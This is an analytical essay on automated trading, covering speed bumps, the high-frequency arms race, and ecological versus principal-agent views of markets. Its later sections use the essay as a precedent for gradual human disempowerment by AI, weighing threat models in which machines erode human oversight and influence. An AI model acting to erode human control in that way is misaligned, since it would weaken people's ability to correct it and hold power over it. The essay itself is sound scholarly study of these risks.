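Besides the kill switch and order limits described earlier, the EU regulation has a requirement that closely fits Knight's case. Once a strategy has repeated itself a set number of times, the firm's system must shut off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This division of labour is sensible because the program can stop in time and a person can then take as long as necessary to decide whether to restart it. But people still have to choose the limit, and if they set it too low, it will interrupt normal trading on busy days, and staff may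 get used to restarting the program without checking why it stopped.

### The race to trade on old prices

Kill switches and circuit breakers deal with occasional failures, while speed bumps, which are short delays that a trading venue applies to orders, address a problem that arises throughout the trading day.

Suppose a market maker offers shares at £10.01, and a jump in the price of a related future suggests that they are now worth £10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while nine other firms see the same jump and try to buy at £10.01. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the market maker has a one-in-ten chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise it loses 4p a share, and it has to widen its spread on other trades to make up for such losses.

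Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured how often traders race to act first. An order book shows only the winner of a race, so they used London Stock Exchange records from nine weeks in autumn 2015 that also included failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute, and races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares. The winner typically beat the first loser by five to ten microseconds, and six firms won 82% of the races.

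The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading outside races, the cost was 0.53 basis points, or about £530 for a pension fund buying £10 million of shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by 17%. They also estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, although this assumes that other markets resemble London's in 2015.

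### Batches and delays

Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim had proposed a remedy in 2015, called frequent batch auctions. An exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then fills them all at a single price. In the example, the market maker's cancellation would normally arrive in the same interval as the other firms' orders, and the exchange would remove the offer before anyone could trade. Even if the market maker didn't react in time, the nine other firms would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up towards £10.05.

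Being ten microseconds faster would help only if the news arrived in the last ten microseconds of the interval. With intervals of a tenth of a second, about one piece of news in 10,000 would arrive that late, so firms would have little reason to pay for a slightly faster connection. Prices would lag behind the news by up to a tenth of a second, which most investors wouldn't notice.

Some venues have tried simpler delays:

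| Venue and rule | Length | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| EBS currency platform, from 2009 | 250 milliseconds | Prevents traders from cancelling a new limit order until this time has passed |
| EBS currency platform, from 2014 | A few milliseconds, varying at random | Collects incoming messages in batches and shuffles each batch |
| IEX share exchange, from 2016 | 350 microseconds | Sends incoming orders through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable |

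IEX's delay matters mainly because it doesn't apply to the prices that IEX's own computers receive from other exchanges. If a share's price changes elsewhere, those computers can update orders linked to the best price in the market before a fast trader can trade against them.

EBS's 2009 rule worked in almost the opposite way. Manual traders had complained that quotes disappeared before they could accept them, so the rule kept quotes available for at least a quarter of a second. Most people need longer than that to notice a quote and act on it. The rule also prevented market makers from withdrawing an outdated price during that time, which should have made it easier for fast programs to trade against them. The 2014 rule is closer to a batch auction, though EBS only shuffles the messages and doesn't fill all the orders at one price.

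Neither delay had much visible effect on price discovery, so they don't seem to have made prices worse. But Chaboud and colleagues compared only the ten trading days before and after each change, too short a period to show whether firms spent less on speed, which was one of the aims of the 2014 rule. Changing the smallest permitted price step had a much clearer effect. After EBS cut the step to a tenth of its size in 2011, the information share of limit orders that matched the best price fell from 11% to 1%, because traders could offer a slightly better price instead.

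There was little evidence on the effects of IEX's delay when it was introduced. Neil Johnson, who led the work on ultrafast events described earlier, warned in *To slow, or not to slow?* (Johnson, 2017) that nobody knew how a delay on one exchange would affect the whole network. In his example, from a single share, batches of late price reports arrived a few milliseconds before sudden price changes. He thinks trading programs may have mistaken each batch for a burst of new trading. One example can't establish this, and those delays were accidental, unlike IEX's, but it is a reason to test a speed bump's effects on other exchanges too.

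### Why no firm can slow down alone

Suppose two trading firms compete for £10 million a year in race profits, and each can spend £3 million a year to stay fast. If only one of them does, it wins every race. If both do or neither does, they split the profits:

| | Firm B stays fast | Firm B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A stays fast** | Each earns £2 million | A earns £7 million, B earns nothing |
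| **Firm A slows down** | A earns nothing, B earns £7 million | Each earns £5 million |

Both firms would be better off if both slowed down. But each firm earns more by staying fast, whatever the other does. The managers may all think the race is a waste of money and still have no good way to leave it. A market maker that slows down alone does even worse, because its rivals will trade against its old prices more often.

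An exchange that wants to slow trading down has a similar problem, because traders can take their orders to a faster exchange. Exchanges also earn money by selling fast connections and data feeds. EBS may have found it easier to introduce delays because it was the main venue for trading euros against dollars, so its customers had fewer alternatives. For shares that trade on more than a dozen exchanges, a regulator would probably have to impose the same rule on all of them, as the US circuit breaker does when it stops trading everywhere at once.

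## Is the market an alien ecology or a tool that still serves people?

Trading firms that would all be better off in a slower market keep paying for speed, because the profit goes to whoever stays fast. In the ecology reading, the whole market works this way, and programs survive by being profitable, whatever anyone wanted the market to do. The tool reading starts from the people whose money is at stake, who choose the programs or hire someone who does, and who can withdraw their money.

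### Strategies as species

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the economist Spyros Skouras, who had co-founded a trading firm, argued for viewing the market as an ecology in *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading* (2011), a Foresight review for the UK government. In their analogy, a trading strategy is a species, the capital invested in it is its population, and pricing errors are its food. Each program can do only a few things, so programs specialise and come to depend on one another.

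To describe who feeds on whom, they use the gain of strategy *A* from strategy *B*:

$$g_{AB} = \frac{\partial r_A}{\partial x_B}$$

Here *r<sub>A</sub>* is the average return of *A* and *x<sub>B</sub>* is the capital in *B*, so the gain is the change in *A*'s return when *B* grows. Two strategies compete if each lowers the other's return, and are symbiotic if each raises it. If *A*'s return rises when *B* grows, but *B*'s return falls when *A* grows, *A* preys on *B*.

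In the main example, a mutual fund wants to hold equal amounts of two similar bank shares. When one rises, the fund sells some of it and buys the other, which pushes both prices back. A pairs trader who expects this sells the risen share short before the fund sells and buys it back more cheaply afterwards, so the fund gets a worse price.

As an invented illustration, let the pairs traders' yearly return, in percent, be 0.1 times the funds' capital minus twice their own, both in billions of dollars:

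| Mutual funds' capital | Pairs traders' capital | Pairs traders' return |
|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $2bn | 6% |
| $100bn | $5bn | 0% |
| $100bn | $6bn | −2% |
| $150bn | $6bn | 3% |

With $2 billion between them, pairs traders make money and reinvest it, so their capital grows towards $5 billion. If past returns attract too many new investors and capital reaches $6 billion, pairs traders lose money and some leave. The amount of pairs trading therefore adjusts without anyone deciding what it should be.

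Some trading strategies create opportunities for each other. When more shares are waiting on the buy side of the order book than on the sell side, the price is more likely to rise, so some programs buy. Their purchases use up the remaining offers and widen the spread. The wide spread attracts market makers, whose new offers restore the balance and give those programs something to buy.

### Profit selects slowly

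Selection would quickly remove pricing errors if investors could tell good strategies from lucky ones. Farmer and Skouras estimate how long this takes from a strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio, *S*. After *t* years, its average return is typically *S*√*t* standard errors above zero. Investors who want two standard errors have to wait (2/*S*)² years, and then as long again while someone tests the strategy with real money:

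$$t = 2\left(\frac{2}{S}\right)^2 = \frac{8}{S^2}$$

For a successful strategy with a Sharpe ratio of one, that is eight years. Data from Farmer's former employer, Prediction Company, suggest that it can take much longer. The correlation between its pairs-trading forecasts and price movements two weeks later fell from about 15% in 1975 to 5% in 1998. Another signal, which a change in disclosure rules made possible in 1983, became stronger for about a decade, so competition was not making that part of the market more efficient.

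*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulates a market of value investors, trend followers and noise traders. On average, capital moved towards a point where all three groups earned about 2% a year. But luck outweighed this tendency, and after 200 simulated years the groups' shares of total wealth were often more than 20% away from that point. Prices also strayed from fundamental value for long periods.

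An evolutionary account of a market does not require machines. *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (Lo, 2004) uses one to reconcile efficient markets with evidence that fear and greed drive investors. Since fear and greed are human traits, such an account is not evidence that a market has become alien.

### No designer, or foreign ends?

The ecology reading is clearly right that nobody designed the market as a whole. Hayek said the same about prices and thought it was a strength. Farmer and Skouras don't make the much stronger claim that the market now pursues ends foreign to people. In their account, the food web depends on activities such as rebalancing, much as animals depend on plants. Funds rebalance because people are saving for retirement or a house. Firms that finish each day with almost no holdings can't all profit by trading only with one another, because one firm's gain is another's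 loss and they all have costs.

Unlike a wild rabbit, a trading strategy also has an owner, who collects its profits. The analogy still supports the more limited worry that a strategy can survive because it makes money for its owner, even if everyone else would be better off without it. Farmer and Skouras say that some strategies make substantial profits while providing little or no social value.

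Automated trading, as sociologists describe it, looks alien from the outside. *How Algorithms Interact* (MacKenzie, 2019) draws on 185 interviews with traders, programmers, exchange staff and others. Trading programs affect one another mostly through the order book. Each trading firm's computers rebuild the book from the exchange's data feed, predict the next price and send orders that change the book for everyone else. Many of these computers, perhaps most, sit in no more than fifteen data centres, where the few people present are mainly guards and maintenance staff.

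Yet people fought over the rules these programs follow. People with recognisable interests designed the parts of the market, although nobody designed the whole. In the 1970s, US regulators considered a single national order book. The New York Stock Exchange and most smaller exchanges saw it as a threat and successfully promoted separate, linked exchanges instead. MacKenzie's *Material Signals* traces three of the most important kinds of data that fast programs trade on to features of US share trading that such conflicts produced.

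### From the saver to the exchange

The tool reading is strongest for a pension saver's money. Each party in the chain gives instructions to the next and has some way to check on it:

| Who | Relies on | Can set | Can observe | Can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saver | Fund | Choice of fund | Returns, fees, holdings after a delay | Savings, where the pension rules allow |
| Fund | Broker | What to buy, how much, by when, price limit | Average price paid | Future orders |
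| Broker | Execution program | Rules and limits | Every order and trade | All waiting orders, immediately |
| Broker | Exchange | Where to send orders, and of what type | Data feed and its own trades | Orders, which can go to another exchange |

The fund can judge its broker by implementation shortfall, the difference between the average price it paid and the price before it started buying. If the share cost $50 at the start and the fund paid $50.10 on average, the shortfall is 20 basis points.

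High-frequency traders are outside this chain. They act for their owners and serve the saver only as a shop serves its customers, by competing for business.

### What savers have gained

Jones (2013), in *What do we know about high-frequency trading?*, argues that this competition has lowered trading costs. Commissions and market makers' earnings on US share trades fell from 1.46% of the amount traded in 1980 to 0.11% in 2006, or from $146 to $11 on a $10,000 trade. Large institutions' trading costs were also lower in 2011 than in 2004.

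Much of the fall in trading costs had causes other than algorithmic trading. The United States deregulated commissions in the 1970s, and exchanges later cut the smallest price step from 12.5 cents to one cent. Better evidence of the effect of algorithms comes from 2003, when the New York Stock Exchange introduced automatic quote updates for a few stocks at a time. Jones and two colleagues compared stocks that already had the new system with those still waiting for it. In the stocks that had it, algorithmic trading increased and spreads narrowed.

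A grant from Citadel, a major user of high-frequency trading, helped fund Jones's review, as its title page discloses. *Getting to the Bottom of the HFT Debate*, from the think tank Demos, notes the funding and urges readers to compare the studies he cites with research that reaches other conclusions. The cost figures don't depend on who paid for the review, but his interpretation deserves more caution. For example, he infers from institutions' falling costs that programs which detect large orders do relatively little harm, but costs might have fallen further without those programs.

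Brogaard and colleagues found that high-frequency traders tend to trade against pricing errors, which is another reason to think that savers benefit. When a fund's large purchase pushes a price temporarily too high, traders who sell as it rises reduce what the fund pays. But these traders also imposed costs on others by trading on better information. And because the data come from a market that already had high-frequency traders, they can't show how other traders would have behaved in a market without high-frequency trading.

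Farmer and Skouras doubt that total trading costs have fallen. They cite an earlier paper by Jones himself, which found that these costs, the cost per trade multiplied by turnover, had not really dropped between 1950 and 2000. Their own calculations suggest that the total rose on the London Stock Exchange in the following decade. If a fund pays a tenth as much per trade but trades ten times as often, its savers pay the same total. Whether this matters depends on why turnover rose, since savers who chose to trade more presumably got something for it.

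### Where the chain breaks

Brokers don't always have the same interests as their clients. Farmer and Skouras write that the execution programs banks offer their brokerage clients are often old versions that the banks' own traders have abandoned and whose weaknesses those traders know. Clients' orders can also help the banks' traders qualify for volume discounts on exchange fees. Farmer and Skouras say these conditions make unfairness possible but don't prove it, and they wrote before the Volcker rule restricted US banks' trading on their own account. But a fund still can't easily tell whether it got a poor price because of the news, the program or someone who spotted its order.

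Fund managers also have reasons to look no further than the next few years. For a strategy with average return *r* and volatility *σ*, the leverage that maximises long-run growth is roughly

$$L = \frac{r}{\sigma^2}$$

If a strategy earns 8% with volatility of 20%, the best leverage is two, which gives an average return of 16% before interest. If competition cuts the 8% to 4%, the best leverage falls to one. But a manager who wants to keep advertising 16% has to use leverage of four. At that level, the gains don't make up for the losses, and the fund would typically shrink by about 15% a year. It could still have several excellent years first, while the manager collects fees.

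Savers can leave the agents who invest for them, but they have little evidence for judging how good those agents are. Scholl and colleagues calculate that it would take roughly 400 years of returns to confirm that a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 beats a share index with a ratio of 0.5. The same difficulty slows the market's selection of better strategies. Savers can compare fees much sooner than they can compare performance.

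Some programs serve their clients by making the market harder to read. The head of a business that sells execution programs told MacKenzie that his job was "trying to obscure what my institutional clients are trying to do". A pension fund benefits from hiding its buy order, but this makes it harder for everyone else to work out why the price is rising.

### What would favour one reading?

One test is whether programs change their behaviour when people change the rules. Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to make others expect a price change. In 2014 a Chicago trader told MacKenzie that most new orders in the futures market were fake. That October, US prosecutors brought the first criminal case under a law that had made convictions easier, and within three weeks the trader's firm detected much less spoofing. This suggests that people were in control, since only people can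 be sent to prison. But he also said that traders were replacing the spoofing orders with others that they still planned to cancel, but used to find out whether other orders were genuine. That looks more like adaptation, so this one trader's account fits both readings.

A better test is whether a strategy that makes money by raising savers' costs can survive. If the chain works, funds should notice the higher costs and move their orders elsewhere, making the strategy unprofitable. The London speed races suggest that this often fails because the added cost is hard to detect. If a fund's costs vary by 50 basis points from order to order, it would need about 36,000 orders to be reasonably sure that the races' cost of 0.53 basis points wasn't due to chance.

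Traders with larger losses and more power have won changes to trading rules. In the currency market, big banks were losing money to fast firms that accepted the banks' outdated quotes. The banks persuaded some trading platforms to give their programs up to a second to reject a trade. MacKenzie's interviewees reported that high-frequency firms then largely switched to posting their own quotes. So the view of the market as a tool that serves people seems to hold best where those using the programs can see a loss and are important enough to make a platform respond. Savers can rarely see such losses and rarely have that influence.

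To test this across whole markets, researchers would need to know which accounts make money from which others. Farmer and Skouras asked for this data in 2011, but most institutions fear that rivals could use even anonymous records to copy their strategies.

### When both are true

Selection by profit serves people only where profit depends on something they value. A market maker usually wins business by offering a better price, so selection usually benefits savers too. A pairs trader, however, can easily profit without helping savers. If the prices of two bank shares have drifted apart by chance, the trader's orders push them back towards value. If a fund is about to rebalance, the same orders can push prices further from value and take money from the fund's savers. The trading program may earn the same profit either way, and its owner may not know which it is doing.

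The choice between the two readings therefore depends on the strategy. For the market as a whole, "ecology" describes well how strategies grow and shrink, while "tool" describes well who owns them and who can stop them. Both descriptions can be accurate even if the results are bad for savers.

### What automation adds

No one person could understand human markets either, and many of the complaints about trading programs predate them. Jones points out that large investors went to great lengths to hide their orders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. Human market makers also made market falls worse in 1962 and 1987. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that people in Chicago's trading pits even admired a successful spoofer.

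Automation changes the relationship between principal and agent. *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* (Borch, 2022) starts with Nick Leeson, whose unauthorised bets brought down Barings bank in 1995. A bank can try to control such a trader with bonuses, contracts and the threat of prison. A program has no self-interest, which removes one source of conflict, but it also can't be deterred. The people who write programs still have interests of their own. Borch reports that trading firms often set their teams to compete with one another, and that managers struggle to keep track of what the teams build.

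When a program learns its own strategy, its developers may not know what they have delegated. Borch's *Machine learning, knowledge risk, and principal-agent problems in automated trading* (2022), based on 213 interviews, concludes that this makes principal-agent problems more severe and changes their form. His later book calls such programs "trading automatons", according to the University of Copenhagen's *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026). Borch argues that it is hard to define the right controls for a program nobody can explain. This is true of controls on the program's reasoning, but less true of a simple automatic limit like the one Knight Capital failed to connect.

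Automation may also remove the people who could step in when programs stop trading. In 2011, Farmer and Skouras thought people were still much better than programs at dealing with unexpected events. They worried that nobody would be left to take over once programs had permanently replaced human traders.

Their analogy may not hold for better programs. They called trading strategies species because the programs of 2011 followed fixed, specialised rules, and they expected more intelligent ones to be a long way off. A learning program can change its strategy without any capital changing hands, and a language model can follow one strategy in the morning and another in the afternoon. A regulator who tracked only how much money each type of fund managed could miss a change in how most of that money was traded.

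## Are automated markets a precedent for gradual human disempowerment?

Trading was one of the first parts of the economy in which programs took over most of the moment-to-moment decisions. Some researchers expect machines to replace people in much the same way across the economy, culture and government, and fear that people will lose influence over all three. They call this gradual disempowerment. Many separate decisions to give machines people's jobs would be enough to cause it, even if no machine rebelled.

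### The argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the argument in six steps:

1. Large systems such as economies and states mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these systems partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
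3. If machines replace that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that harm people, machines may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The damage spreads, because economic power can buy political influence, which can bring more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle even to stay alive.

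The second step is the least familiar. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because customers earn money through their own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future without human work to states that depend on oil revenue. Such states have less reason to listen to their citizens because they don't need tax revenue from them.

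Competition can push managers to hand over control even if they would rather keep it, because a company that insists on human oversight of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't.

People might not notice their disempowerment, because they could be getting richer. Suppose people direct everything an economy produces, and then output grows twentyfold while the part they direct only doubles. They have twice as much as before but direct only a tenth of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because machines outbid them for land and energy.

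Kulveit and colleagues write that "some small amount of choices have already been delegated" to programs, and they list trading as an example. In describing absolute disempowerment, they write that "financial markets might move too quickly for human participants to engage with them".

Over short periods, markets already move too fast for people, but savers still use them through funds and brokers, and the speed hasn't made savers destitute. This speed is therefore not much of a warning sign by itself.

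A commenter on the LessWrong forum thought the version of *Gradual Disempowerment* posted there needed more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. Trading can supply some, because researchers have measured its automation for years.

### Displacement and competition

The record clearly supports the claim that machines displace people, as the fall in manual traders' information share on EBS shows.

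Much of what people gave up was the work of carrying out orders. In an example from a lecture by Osterrieder (2026), a person at a fund decides to buy 500,000 shares, and machines decide everything else about the order. The person makes a tiny fraction of the decisions but still determines what the fund owns.

The dealers who lost this work also lost it to other people, who wrote and owned the programs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people usually compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI acting alone. Trading provides good evidence about the first kind of competition but little about the second.

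Still, automating even a narrow task can remove a safeguard that nobody designed. The mutual fund company whose selling contributed to the 2010 Flash Crash had made a similar sale earlier, far more slowly and partly by hand. On 6 May, a person would probably have slowed down as buyers disappeared, but the selling program sped up. A person slowing down is a small example of the influence that Kulveit and colleagues think people have without trying.

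The speed race supports the claim about competitive pressure, but the pressure seems much weaker where people choose investments. A market maker can see quickly that its quotes are too slow, but investors may need decades of returns to distinguish a good fund from a lucky one. A fund with human managers can therefore survive for years even if a program would do better. By industry accounts, AI-driven investing still wasn't a major share of the market in 2026. A fund's cost may eventually matter more than its performance, since savers can compare costs more easily.

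### Understanding and human interests

The evidence on whether automation has made markets harder for people to understand is mixed. Investigators had detailed order records for the 2014 jump in Treasury prices and still couldn't say what caused it. But regulators can now find out who sent an order much more easily than they could in 2010, and people often couldn't explain price moves before automation either. The loss of understanding is clearest for programs that learn their own strategies, which are also the programs most like the AI that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. The evidence about these programs may therefore matter more in future than it has so far.

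The record mostly contradicts the idea that automated markets have drifted far from human interests. Savers pay less per trade than they did in 1980, though much of that fall had causes other than automation, and share prices still help predict what companies will earn.

Some evidence supports the fourth step, in which machines pursue harmful rewards more effectively. Markets have always rewarded traders who got ahead of someone else's large order, and fast programs seem to be good at it. But most of the harm researchers have measured, such as the cost of the London speed races, is modest. A loss of research into companies' long-term prospects would be more serious, but the evidence for it is weaker.

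### Does the loss spread, and can people reverse it?

The record offers almost no evidence on whether a loss of human influence in markets spreads to other systems. Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape laws and public attitudes. In finance, Citadel helped to fund a review favourable to high-frequency trading, and large banks persuaded currency platforms to let them reject trades. But in both of these cases people were pursuing their own firms' interests, as they would have without automation.

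A better example is how companies have changed the wording of their reports to suit the programs that read them. This is a real but small case of machines in one system affecting how people communicate in another. Kulveit and colleagues expect writers and artists to cater to machine audiences as those audiences grow.

Trading has so far been a counterexample to permanent disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people often delegate decisions but keep the means to change the goals, the rules and who has authority. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic way of regaining their influence. After the Flash Crash, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, which covered 5.5 million shares according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025). Regulators and exchanges then changed the rules.

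Lawfare credits human intervention with making up the losses of 2010. This is only partly right, because the E-mini steadied after an automatic pause.

These measures undid bad trades, but they didn't bring back manual trading, which would be much harder. Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms stop developing human skills once they expect machines to take over, which then makes the machines more necessary. Firms could likewise stop training the staff who are supposed to step in when trading programs fail. Taxes and trading rules can keep high-frequency traders out of a market, as they did in Shanghai, but removing these traders once a market depends on them is probably harder.

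### The owners are still people

Trading programs own nothing, so their profits go to the trading firms' owners, and some of the savings go to investors. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, makes a similar point about the whole economy. If machines made human work worthless, wages would disappear, but some people would still own companies and other assets, and AI could invest for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, cheap copying could push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax whatever was left.

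Most people could still lose nearly all their influence in such an economy, because only a small fraction of them own much capital. But that would concentrate power among a few humans. The post's guess is that everyone losing power despite technically well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Fast trading fits this view fairly well, because six firms won most of the London races.

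A loss of relative power may not be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's (2025) announcement of the paper, Matthew Barnett notes that the aristocracy lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, and that people generally don't regard this as bad. But the aristocrats' influence went to other people, and it isn't obvious that people would benefit as much if influence passed to machines.

Execution is also unusually easy to delegate, because the fund decides what it wants and can measure how well the program did. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish earlier machines, which took over narrow tasks and left people to do more complex ones, from AI that might do the complex ones as well. Most trading automation so far is like the earlier machines. Trading is therefore a weak precedent for disempowerment, and the modest harm from execution programs is little reassurance about AI that decides what to own.

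The other main defence is that people can stop the programs. In a forum discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter argues that corrigibility would solve the problem. An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it lets people correct it or shut it down. A trading program with a working kill switch fits that definition, yet kill switches haven't ended the speed race, because programs can obey their owners while the owners still compete with each other. The commenter may mean something more demanding than a kill switch by "corrigibility", but it would have to address competition between owners to answer Kulveit and colleagues.

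### What is ownership worth if programs also choose and vote?

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, doubts that ownership protects people for long. In an interview published by Robert Wiblin, he points out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but mostly missed out on the new wealth it created. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads.

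A share gives its owner a claim on profits, a vote at company meetings and the right to sell. Most savers already use these rights through a chain of funds and brokers. Suppose one program picks the shares, a second votes them and a third advises the regulator on whether the first two are safe. The saver still owns the same shares, and people may still sign off on every decision. But each check on a program now depends on another program, and all three might share a mistake because they use the same underlying model.

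Programs have begun to help with shareholder voting. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management business, which looks after more than $7 trillion, dropped ISS and Glass Lewis, the two firms that had advised it on how to vote. Fortune (2026) reports that the business will now rely solely on Proxy IQ, its in-house AI platform. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), the platform manages votes, analyses data from over 3,000 annual meetings and gives portfolio managers recommendations.

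Managers still have the final say if they can reject those recommendations. The program also mainly replaced the judgment of outside advisers, whom managers had relied on before. But a final say gives people little control if nobody has time to use it. At ten votes per meeting, managers would face 30,000 decisions a year and could look closely at only a small fraction of them.

Owners could hire their own AI advisers, but even loyal ones might not be enough. Duvenaud imagines monkeys who live in a valuable forest next to a city. Some have human representatives who sincerely argue on their behalf, but humans make all the important decisions, and some of those humans care only about their own growth and security. The monkeys would also struggle to judge whether their representatives had made a good deal. Savers have a milder form of this problem when they judge a fund manager.

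*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* asks why the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if they had truthful AI to warn them, and argues that such a small group should be able to cooperate. The speed race shows that a group's small size isn't enough for cooperation, since six firms dominated the race and none had a good way to leave. But people who expected to lose everything would have a much stronger reason to reach an agreement than those firms, which stood to waste some money.

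The argument from ownership also depends on states continuing to enforce property rights. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes researchers who accept that AI could make people economically less relevant but avoid thinking through what this would do to the state or culture. Someone who expects shares to protect people needs to explain why courts and governments would keep protecting shareholders after the state had little other need for them. This is possible, since courts already protect many people who do no paid work, but most of those people live in states that depend on other people's work.

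### Slow decay or resistance?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes another slow route to catastrophe. In her accumulative account, many smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a shock it might once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. In her example, set in 2040, AI trading systems have made markets unstable through "cascade failures", in which programs interact in ways that go beyond ordinary flash crashes. A cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents, the weakened markets collapse, and the turmoil grows into unrest and war.

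Vredenburgh's *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* draws on Kasirzadeh's account to argue that a rival model of AI risk leaves out some of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Trading is a reasonable place to look for the kind of build-up Kasirzadeh describes. If Kasirzadeh's account fits, each failure should leave markets less able to cope with the next.

So far, failures have more often led to repairs, such as the price limits that exchanges introduced after the Flash Crash. These limits work even if nobody can predict what a trading program will do. This fits the approach in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which recommends resilience as the main defence against catastrophic risks.

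Resilience could still be declining in ways that don't show until a crisis, for example if more firms rely on similar models or fewer staff know how to trade without them. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that such effects are too complex to track, and replies that the complexity is a reason to monitor them more closely. Closer monitoring seems sensible for markets, where regulators already have much of the data.

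*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes the most detailed recent criticism. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe feedback that makes things worse and leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the process. People notice what is happening to them, organise and fight back, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811–12. He also expects countries with different institutions to take different paths. Even the expectation of very powerful AI might cause an upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", that changes how the technology develops.

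The history of trading supports Jedlička on several points. People repeatedly changed the rules after a crash, large banks resisted fast traders, and countries treated those traders differently. But this resistance mostly followed visible losses and came from people with the power to change something. Savers who lost half a basis point to speed races had little chance of noticing, let alone organising. Gradual disempowerment could meet equally little resistance if its harms were small at first and spread over many people. Jedlička accepts that it might continue for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it.

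Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, and they propose limits on what AI may own and how it may participate in markets. They worry that the more profit these limits cost companies, the harder companies would work to get around them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have stronger AI to help. But this can take a long time. The exchanges needed twelve years to complete the US audit trail, which records orders but can't show why a learning program placed them.

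### What would make the precedent stronger or weaker?

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI mainly makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and what part it plays in lobbying and financial regulation. For markets, the signs to look for might be these:

| What to watch | Would strengthen the precedent | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Investment goals | Programs choose most holdings and revise their own goals | People set the goals and can change them |
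| Share votes | Managers approve recommendations without reading them | Managers or savers set the voting policy and check the results |
| Ability to step in | Firms can't operate safely without their programs | Firms regularly practise switching them off |
| Regulation | Regulators depend on the same models as the firms they supervise | Regulators can test firms' programs independently |
| Measured harms | Harms persist long after researchers have measured them | New rules reduce them |

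Some of these signs would be easy to misread. If a fund's managers never overrule its voting program, the program may be very good, or the managers may have stopped paying attention. The fund could give a sample of its savers the arguments on each side of a few disputed questions, ask how they would vote, and compare their answers with the votes it cast. A large gap would suggest that the savers no longer had much say through their shares.
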